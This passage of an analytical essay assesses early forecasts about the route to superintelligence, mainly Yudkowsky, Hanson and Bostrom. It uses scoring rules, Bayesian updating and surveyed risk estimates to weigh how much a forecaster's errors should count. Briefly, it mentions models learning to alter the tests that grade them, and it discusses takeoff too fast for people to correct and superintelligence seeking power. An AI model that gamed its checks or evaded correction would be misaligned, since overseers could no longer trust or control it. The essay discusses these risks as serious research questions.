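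Overall, 1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better, and thought a reasonable reader could say anything from "about the same" to "much better". Some commenters found this too generous to Hanson, because they thought his theory of intelligence as a large collection of tools implied that deep learning should not have worked at all. Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, had already found passages that support them. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Davis reported that Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. That second claim bears on the trained-network route more directly than anything in the table, and it looks poor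 in hindsight.

### Yudkowsky's claim that events went further his way

Yudkowsky also thinks he did better than Hanson. He has said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. By his account, Hanson expected an AI to need separate training for each of many subjects, while Yudkowsky had argued that people can design cars even though evolution gave them no "Car Design Cortex". He says GPT-3 then had a simpler design and could do more than he had expected.

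1a3orn searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and could not find that argument. The book does claim that an AI good enough for biological research would need a mind that could also learn many other jobs. This prediction of breadth looks good in 2026, when the same model can write software and prove theorems, but it is not a prediction that the design would be simple.

Yudkowsky was also wrong if reality lay even further from Hanson's position than his own did. Suppose that, on a scale from 0, for an AI made of countless special-purpose tools, to 10, for one simple network that learns everything, Hanson stood at 2, Yudkowsky at 6 and reality at 9. Yudkowsky would be much closer than Hanson but still three points off. He acknowledges this error, calling it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise. He had thought that fast progress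 would require tricks such as recursive self-improvement, but he now finds it plausible that networks could reach human level without them. In the 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he took up Ngo's suggestion that he had been wrong about self-improvement, and he has described the growth of AI's abilities without it as an example of how the future surprises people.

He also chose the scale for comparing the forecasts. On a scale from clever algorithms to computing power, events so far have been closer to Hanson's view.

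### Christiano's criticisms

Christiano gave a mixed verdict on the debate in 2022, in comments under Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how optimistic to be about AI, and had looked unusually good in expecting general methods to beat methods engineered for each subject. But the debate had been about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and AI projects had grown to billion-dollar scale. Christiano thought nine people conquering the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008.

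Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about thirty staff when it released GPT-2. Christiano answered that far fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, but that the model was very far from taking over the world and projects were growing quickly. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

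In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) questioned Yudkowsky's judgement of how science works. He mentioned the small-group view again, along with Yudkowsky's prediction that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, the particle whose discovery they announced in 2012. The prediction has nothing to do with AI, but Christiano used it to argue that Yudkowsky had misjudged a mature scientific field. In a forum thread about the failed prediction, *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*, one reader asked whether anybody had catalogued all of Yudkowsky's predictions as right, wrong or undecided, which a fair score would require.

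Christiano added that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions about AI over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people like Christiano. This may be true, but it can't be checked because the predictions were never made. Christiano's post also opens with a long list of points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky, including that AI might seize power abruptly and that the world could change beyond recognition within years of AI's first large effects.

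### Why the graders disagree

Jotto999 argued that none of this amounts to a forecasting record. A forecaster with a real record publishes predictions in advance, words them so everyone will agree on whether they came true, attaches probabilities, and makes enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky has avoided making such predictions about AI timelines. He has written that he fears his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and that naming years might harm people's mental health. He has accepted a few bets, including one with Christiano.

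Without probabilities, graders can only count points, and the result depends on which of several defensible choices they make about what to count. Hanson wins three to two on the five questions in the table. But the questions about exchanging knowledge and sharing improvements are nearly the same, and if they count as one, the score is tied at two. Adding Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark puts Yudkowsky ahead, and adding Yudkowsky's basement scenario ties the score again.

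Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on most questions about what would work, including Cyc, emulation and learning from raw data, with computing power as the large exception. Hanson was closer on who would build AI, because he expected an industry whose members learn from one another rather than a lone team. Garfinkel and Christiano gave a lot of weight to the question of who would build AI, which helps explain why they judged Yudkowsky more harshly than he judges himself.

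Which methods would work is the more relevant question for judging forecasts of the route to superintelligence. Yudkowsky earned most of his points on that question by rejecting methods that failed. He was right about Cyc and, so far, about emulation, but neither judgement was a reason to expect trained networks to succeed.

### What a proper score would look like

If the early writers had given probabilities, a logarithmic score could have compared a weighted list of routes with a confident bet on one. It depends only on the probability *p* that a forecaster gave to whatever happened:

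cost in bits = −log₂(*p*)

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gave the correct route a probability of 100% receives no penalty, and each halving of that probability adds one bit. A probability of 10% gives a penalty of 3.3 bits, and 1% gives 6.6 bits.

Two hypothetical forecasters in 2008 illustrate how the logarithmic scoring rule works. The cautious one gives emulation 40%, designed self-improving AI 50% and trained networks 10%. The confident one gives them 90%, 9% and 1%. If trained networks reach superintelligence first, the cautious forecaster's penalty is 3.3 bits and the confident one's is 6.6. If emulation gets there first, the penalties are 1.3 and 0.15. The rule therefore rewards confident forecasts that prove right, punishes those that prove wrong, and gives some credit for assigning the correct route a modest probability. But if trained networks come first, even the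 cautious forecaster does worse than someone who gave each route a third, whose penalty would be only 1.6 bits.

The rule also discourages bluffing. If you think an event has a 10% chance but say 1% to sound decisive, your expected penalty is 0.68 bits, compared with 0.47 bits if you had said 10%.

This rule could be applied to one pair of numbers from the debate. If we take Hanson's chance of a sudden leap to power by a single hand-coded AI as exactly 1%, and his guess at Yudkowsky's as exactly 10%, the penalty for such a leap would be 6.6 bits for Hanson and 3.3 for Yudkowsky. If it never happens, the penalties will be about 0.01 and 0.15 bits. Years without such a leap can therefore do little to show whose estimate was better. Yudkowsky also never confirmed the figure that Hanson guessed for him.

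A logarithmic score would not have settled every dispute, because it depends on which question is scored. Suppose a forecaster gave artificial intelligence a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence first, including 10% for trained networks. If trained networks won, the penalty would be 0.7 bits if the question was whether AI would beat emulation, and 3.3 bits if it was which kind of AI would win. Bostrom's ranking would do well on the first question, but his book has too little detail to be graded on the second. The arrival of superintelligence is also a single event, so a careless forecaster could outscore a careful one by luck, and only a long series of forecasts can distinguish luck from skill.

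### What everyone else expected

A forecaster who was badly wrong may still have done better than most people, but there is little evidence of what others expected in the years of the debate. In 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, recalled the range of opinion in Yudkowsky's circles about ten years earlier. As he remembered it, Yudkowsky was at one end, expecting general AI soon and thinking it very important, while people at the other end thought it would never arrive or never matter. A typical view was that it might be important but was 50 to 100 years away. This is one person's memory of a small community, but it suggests that Yudkowsky was ahead of his peers on the importance of AI, whatever he got wrong about the method.

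The researchers Hanson questioned give some idea of mainstream opinion. Melanie Mitchell, who studies how machines make analogies, told him that her field had covered about 5% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At a constant pace, the rest would take another 380. In 2022 Christiano gave OpenAI's language model ten puzzles of the kind she had worked on, in which a program sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. The model got nine right. A reader of Mitchell's estimate would not have expected this so soon, although solving these puzzles is not the same as human-level analogy.

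The survey by Bostrom and Müller is of little help as a baseline for forecasts of which route would win. Researchers could choose several approaches, so nobody can work out how much the winning route should lower their scores.

Forecasters were slow to revise their dates even when trained networks were already the leading approach. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. David Johnston, a participant on the forecasting site Metaculus, said he had expected weakly general AI in 2034, when the site's users as a group expected it in 2042, and that he changed his forecast to 2026 because of Gato. Yudkowsky mocked the site's forecasters for needing such obvious evidence before they revised their dates. Jotto999 pointed out that Yudkowsky had not published a forecast of his own to compare with theirs.

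Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the best recent comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which checked forecasts against what happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

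The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

Todd expected faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. In 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. It has since done so, which gives his forecast a logarithmic scoring penalty of 3.8 bits. He attributes the errors partly to his doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would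 last, and his forecasts were often midway between the old trend and the new one.

These results make it harder to treat underestimating neural networks as a failing peculiar to Yudkowsky, because people who had GPT-4 and far more data than anyone had in 2008 made the same kind of mistake. But this does not excuse all of his errors. The forecasters in Todd's comparison already knew which route was ahead and misjudged its speed, whereas Yudkowsky had doubted that neural networks would go so far. Around 2000, he had also erred in the other direction, predicting dates for nanotechnology and superhuman AI that were much too early.

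The heads of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, though they were slightly too optimistic. He found that anyone who allowed six to eighteen months for what they promised within six would have done well. But the company heads also had products to sell and money to raise, which gave them a reason to predict fast progress whether or not they expected it. If progress had been slower, such predictions would have put them among the worst forecasters.

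## When an error about the route should lower trust in other claims

Few people can check every step of the case that superintelligence would kill everyone, so many of them borrow a probability from somebody who has studied the question for longer. Adopting someone's probability because it is theirs is deference. Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's failed predictions because he thought newcomers were deferring to him too much. A mistaken expectation about the route might be another reason to defer less, to Yudkowsky or to any of the other early writers. The argument for this has four steps:

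1. The writer was wrong about the route.
2. The error came from a way of reasoning that the writer also used to reach other claims.
3. Readers cannot fully check those other claims.
4. So readers should give the writer's probabilities less weight.

An error about the route can lower trust in a writer's reliability, but it doesn't settle how dangerous superintelligence is. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions Yudkowsky's old forecast about nanotechnology, but adds that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

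### How much a miss shows

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a writer's model of intelligence is sound, meaning good enough to give reliable answers to the other questions. The writer then turns out to be wrong about the route. By Bayes' rule, the new chance that the model is sound is:

P(sound given miss) = P(sound) × P(miss given sound) ÷ P(miss)

Missing the route is weak evidence against any one person's model if nearly everyone missed it. To use invented numbers, suppose we start with 0.5 trust that a person's model is sound. If people with sound models had a 0.6 chance of missing the route and people with unsound ones had a 0.9 chance, the overall chance of a miss was 0.75, and a miss lowers trust to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 0.75 = 0.4. If the route was so hard to foresee that the chances were 0.9 and 0.95, trust falls only to about 0.49.

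Deciding which pair of numbers fits 2008 is harder. Most people in the field did not foresee what trained networks would do, which favours the second pair. But they may have missed it because they all had the same unsound model, in which case the fact that so many were wrong excuses none of them. The best evidence that a sound model would have helped is that a few people, such as Shane Legg and later Dario Amodei, did much better. By that standard, Yudkowsky's surprise at GPT-4 counts against him more than his jokes about the networks of 2008, because by 2023 others had publicly backed scaling and been proved right.

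The formula should be applied once per miss only if the misses are independent. Three independent misses, each with a 0.6 chance under a sound model and a 0.9 chance under an unsound one, would reduce trust from 0.5 to about 0.23. But if a single mistaken belief caused all three, the last two add almost no evidence, and trust should stay near 0.4. Successes count in the same way, so anyone who reads only a list of failures will trust the writer too little. For example, if a writer with a sound model had a 0.9 chance of seeing that Cyc would fail, and a writer with an unsound one had a 0.6 chance, getting Cyc right would exactly cancel one miss and bring trust back to 0.5.

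In *The Doom Franchise*, Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) gives a much broader reason for discounting AI doom. He compares the people who warn about superintelligence to earlier groups that expected the end of the world. His main examples come from the overpopulation scare. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and a computer model called World3 then made similar warnings look scientific. Recht's argument relies only on Yudkowsky and Bostrom resembling people who were wrong, so it would apply even if neither had made an error.

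Recht's criticism of extending exponential curves until they reach disaster fits some recent AI forecasts, but it fits Yudkowsky less well, because in 2008 he mocked people who extrapolated from computing power. Forecasters who extended the curves of AI progress have also lately tended to be too cautious. Failed prophecies are a reason to start out sceptical of a new one, but they don't show whether its argument has the same flaw.

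### What caused the error

Someone who expected neural networks to succeed in 2040 might have misjudged how quickly computer chips would improve. That mistake is irrelevant to what a superintelligence would want. But someone who thought networks could not succeed until people understood intelligence was wrong about intelligence itself, and probably relied on the same idea in other claims.

A commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* argued that worldviews are usually "local", meaning that they give strong predictions about a few things and weak ones about the rest. The commenter had often seen this in participants' models in MIRI's published discussions. An error therefore matters most when the writer's model strongly predicted something about that subject. Yudkowsky's model strongly predicted that building a mind without a theory of minds would be very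 slow.

Yudkowsky's basement scenario, in which a few deep insights were enough for a small team to build a mind, was based on the same idea. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI methods of the time heavily influenced this picture. They were closer to traditional programming than today's methods are, so he talked about coding an AI rather than training one.

Garfinkel found four main reasons for the picture in the debate with Hanson. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte. The brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system. Natural selection is a simple procedure, yet it produced human minds. Only a small change in design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees do no science.

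These observations suggest that the recipe for a mind could be short, but a short recipe may still need an enormous amount of computation. Garfinkel accepted that ten million lines of code might be enough to train a system that could do whatever a given person can, but pointed out that computing power could still be the main obstacle. The comparison with chimpanzees is also ambiguous, because human brains are about three times as large, so some of the gap in ability may come from size. Yudkowsky inferred from the recipe's simplicity that a small team with the right insight could build a mind, and that inference led him both to doubt neural networks and to expect a basement project. His error about networks should therefore considerably lower trust in his expectation of a sudden takeoff.

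An error about takeoff speed should lower trust in the core case by less. Garfinkel regards a fast takeoff as a central premise of the classic arguments, and it supports the claim that people could not correct a superintelligence. But a takeoff that lasted a year instead of a week might still be too fast for people to correct the system. Someone who doubts Yudkowsky's view of takeoff speed has reason to be more hopeful about correction, but not to assume that it will work.

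Yudkowsky thought people had to understand intelligence both to build it and to make it safe. He was wrong about building it, and both beliefs may rest on the same intuition, that complicated things don't come out right by accident. But tinkering works when people can see a failure and try again, as the Montgolfiers could with their balloons. Whether that applies to safety depends on whether people would survive the first serious failure. Someone who thinks they would should now trust Yudkowsky's safety claim less, while someone who thinks they wouldn't has an independent reason to keep believing it.

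In one of his conversations with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky was wrong about self-improvement and about consequentialism "in a related way". Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their effects on the world, and Yudkowsky expects any sufficiently capable AI to do a lot of it. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improvement had relied too much on a powerful abstraction. If Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism have the same fault, there is also reason to put less trust in the premise that superintelligence would seek power. However, companies now deliberately train AI agents to pursue long tasks, which supports that premise independently of his theory.

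Some claims about danger depend on a belief about the route. A reader who summarised *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* described one case. Yudkowsky doubted that current methods would scale to general AI. Researchers design their alignment techniques for current methods, so he could expect those techniques to be useless for their replacements. Pope answered that improvements in capability had usually worked well with existing alignment techniques, and he expected this to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares now say it is unclear whether language models will reach superintelligence. To that extent, they have given up this reason for pessimism, though they have others.

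Other mistakes are probably isolated. Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to make images, were too finicky to have worked at the first attempt, but they did. A commenter on Pope's post *My Objections* counted this against Yudkowsky, though the commenter had also heard that many others had tried similar ideas and failed. An error about the history of one technique would normally mean very little. It would mean more if Yudkowsky made it by assuming that difficult inventions never work the first time, because he makes much the same assumption about aligning a superintelligence.

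### The same test for Hanson and Bostrom

Hanson's reassuring claims depend on his model of intelligence at least as much as Yudkowsky's alarming claims depend on Yudkowsky's model. Hanson viewed the mind as a large collection of tools, and that view supported his long timetable, his doubts about a sudden leap to power, and his emulation forecast. The range of tasks a trained network can do counts against that view, so anyone who found his long timetable comforting should now find it much less so.

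His error about the route should not lower trust in all of his claims. He expected improvements to spread between projects, and so far they have, which is some evidence against one project getting far ahead of all the others. His account of what happens to wages when workers become cheap to copy comes from ordinary economics and does not depend on how their minds work.

*How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by Luu, checks the record of a prominent critic of the AI industry who is outside this debate. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% that year and by another 22% in 2025. In 2022 Luu had reviewed predictions by well-known futurists and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. The argument for discounting a writer's other claims requires this separate check of the reasoning,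 because whether a prediction came true doesn't reliably show whether the reasoning behind it was good.

Bostrom correctly ranked AI ahead of whole brain emulation as a route to superintelligence, but partly for the wrong reason, so he deserves less credit than if his explanation had held up. His warning of a sudden jump in ability fits a designed program better than a trained one, so it deserves somewhat less trust. His error about the route is no reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis, because he never derived it from a view about how engineers would build AI. He also gave fewer probabilities than Yudkowsky did, so readers have fewer estimates of his to defer to.

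Collier dates most of the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to blog posts and papers from between 2005 and 2008. Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks when he developed it, but that timing alone is not a reason to distrust all of it, since he could have been right about other things. To justify lowering trust in a particular claim, a critic has to show that it depended on the mistaken idea.

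### When readers can check the argument

If a reader can follow an argument and check its premises, its author's record hardly matters. Yudkowsky (2007) explained why in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the path is slippery 90% of the time the sprinkler is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the path is slippery is 9%. If you can see the sprinkler running, the chance is 90%, and knowing that it is night doesn't change it.

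An expert's belief is likewise evidence that a good argument exists, because true claims tend to have good arguments and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Once you have the argument, the expert's belief adds little. Yudkowsky imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If both produce equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist's claim is at most slightly more credible.

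A reader can check the claim that a model may learn to alter the tests that grade it by considering why training would reward this and looking up cases where models have done it. Yudkowsky's views on neural networks in 2008 are irrelevant to such an argument, as is the fact that he worried about AI before almost anyone else.

Yudkowsky acknowledged limits to judging a claim by its argument rather than by the expert's authority. Experts are more likely to know about opposing evidence, which a reader cannot discover by studying only the evidence they present. Judging whether one step follows from another may take intuitions from thirty years of experience. The reader also has to understand the argument; otherwise the expert is "uttering mystical syllables".

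Suppose a case for doom has five steps, and a careful reader is 97% sure of each one given the steps before it. The reader should be about 86% sure that all five hold. To reach the 99.5% that Yudkowsky reportedly gave, the reader would need to be 99.9% sure of every step. Yudkowsky could answer that things could go wrong in many separate ways, so his case does not need every step. But the reader would then have to judge how independent those ways are and whether anybody has overlooked a solution. Most people would have to rely on his judgment for that, and his record is evidence of how reliable his judgment is.

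An error about the route should also lower trust in claims that rest on reasons a writer keeps private. Yudkowsky declined to describe his ideas for reaching AGI without scaling, and Byrnes has not published his full case against language models. They may have good grounds for this, but readers who cannot see an argument have to rely on trust in its author.

A reader may be unable to judge even a published argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to those rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. Reading other cranks helped, because they were just as persuasive but their theories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should believe the professors.

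Alexander's point follows from Bayes' rule. If a reader finds 80% of both sound and unsound arguments convincing, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is sound. If the reader finds only 40% of unsound arguments convincing, being convinced doubles the odds that the argument is sound. Someone who agrees with Collier, then with Harms's reply, and then with Collier's answer to Harms may be in much the same position as Alexander was with Velikovsky. But that reader has no expert consensus to defer to, because experts disagree about the size of the risk by a factor of twenty or more.

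Deference can do harm even when the person is worth listening to. *The problem of graceful deference* describes Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on the danger from AGI, but argues that his influence led a whole community to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. It calls this a "distributed correlated failure". The writer also regrets having once justified a choice of research with an elaborate theory, when the main reason was that Yudkowsky was working on the problem. Being open about such deference helps others avoid counting ten people who all got their estimate from Yudkowsky as ten independent sources.

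### Originality and reliable probabilities

In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo argued that a mixed record comes with doing original work. He added that hindsight makes it hard to see how few people could have come up with the arguments about AI risk, and how many foolish things everyone else would have said if they had tried. He agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, and thought people should defer to him mainly on which ideas to take seriously.

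Garfinkel answered that he did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but that whether someone is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether their probabilities deserve unusual weight. He did not think the first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously is now the best judge of whether it is true, and he thought the same of the physicist who first proposed that quantum mechanics implies many worlds.

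Garfinkel thought pioneers should still get somewhat more weight than others, all else being equal, partly because they have had longer to think. But they may also be attached to their theory, and some may have been early because they were overconfident and believed a claim before the evidence justified it. Someone who starts out dismissive and later changes their mind has at least shown some openness. Garfinkel gave the example of Holden Karnofsky, who publicly doubted the danger from AI, came to take it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

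Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that Ngo's advice suited people whose job is to find new ideas, whereas someone with a budget has to act on the actual probabilities. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, a figure Shah had only second-hand, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000, because AI ends that future in all the others. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. A funder choosing between AI and pandemics would therefore decide very differently in the two cases.

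Ngo preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give real weight to the corrected worldview. He imagined a project whose value depended on a few claims that Yudkowsky thought 90% likely and Ngo thought 10% likely. He halved Yudkowsky's 90% to allow for overconfidence and gave the result 30% of the weight, which yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2. Deferring to Yudkowsky therefore only doubled Ngo's estimate of the project's value. Shah replied that this was a strange way to compare projects, since it leaves out how much each would achieve if the claims were true.

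Ngo's reply is a good reason to read Yudkowsky but not to adopt his stated probabilities, which both sides agreed nobody should take literally.

### Whether accuracy carries over

Research on forecasting began with doubts about expertise. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected Cold War analysts disagreed fundamentally. Superforecasters do well on geopolitics but were among the worst at predicting AI in Todd's comparison, which suggests that forecasting skill is not general.

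In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

Accuracy can even vary between questions about AI. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now, although they expected much slower progress in mathematics and programming than occurred.

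The form of a question also affects how well it can be forecast. Specialised AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. The central claim about superintelligence is conditional, because it says what will follow if people build one. Causal questions are harder still. The institute is studying them with a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with the arrival of superintelligence.

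A bad record of predicting the route to superintelligence is fairly weak evidence about someone's judgement of the danger, unless the same mistake affected both the predictions and the judgement. A good record is weak evidence too. The heads of AI companies made the best forecasts of the pace of progress, probably in part because they knew what their own staff were working on, but they can't learn from that whether a superintelligence would obey people.

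### Which estimate to move towards

Someone who loses trust in a forecaster has to rely more on other estimates. Garfinkel suggested giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk, though he warned that those who join this group may tend to overestimate the danger. Pope rejects many of Yudkowsky's arguments but still estimates a substantial risk, and so does MacAskill in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two higher estimates, from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

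| Person | Year | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 2022 | existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century | low to middle single digits |
| Pope | 2023 | doom from AI | about 5% |
| MacAskill | 2025 | existential catastrophe from AI | 1% to 10% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | above 10% |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | misaligned AI makes normal life impossible within a year | about 20% |

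These estimates cover different events and periods, so averaging them would be misleading. Shlegeris's estimate includes wars and other collateral damage that most people might survive. None of the five is close to zero, and Garfinkel called even his own figure extremely high.

Suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky's model a 0.5 chance of being sound, would put the risk at 99% if it is, and would otherwise accept Pope's 5%. The reader's overall estimate of the risk is then 52%. If the error about the route reduces trust in the model to 0.4, the estimate falls to about 43%. If trust falls to 0.1, the estimate is about 14%. A reader who ignores Yudkowsky completely would estimate 5%.

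Discounting a reassuring forecaster raises a reader's estimate of the risk. If the reader gives equal weight to one person's estimate of 1% and other people's estimate of 10%, the combined estimate is 5.5%. Cutting the reassuring forecaster's weight from 50% to 40% raises it to 6.4%.
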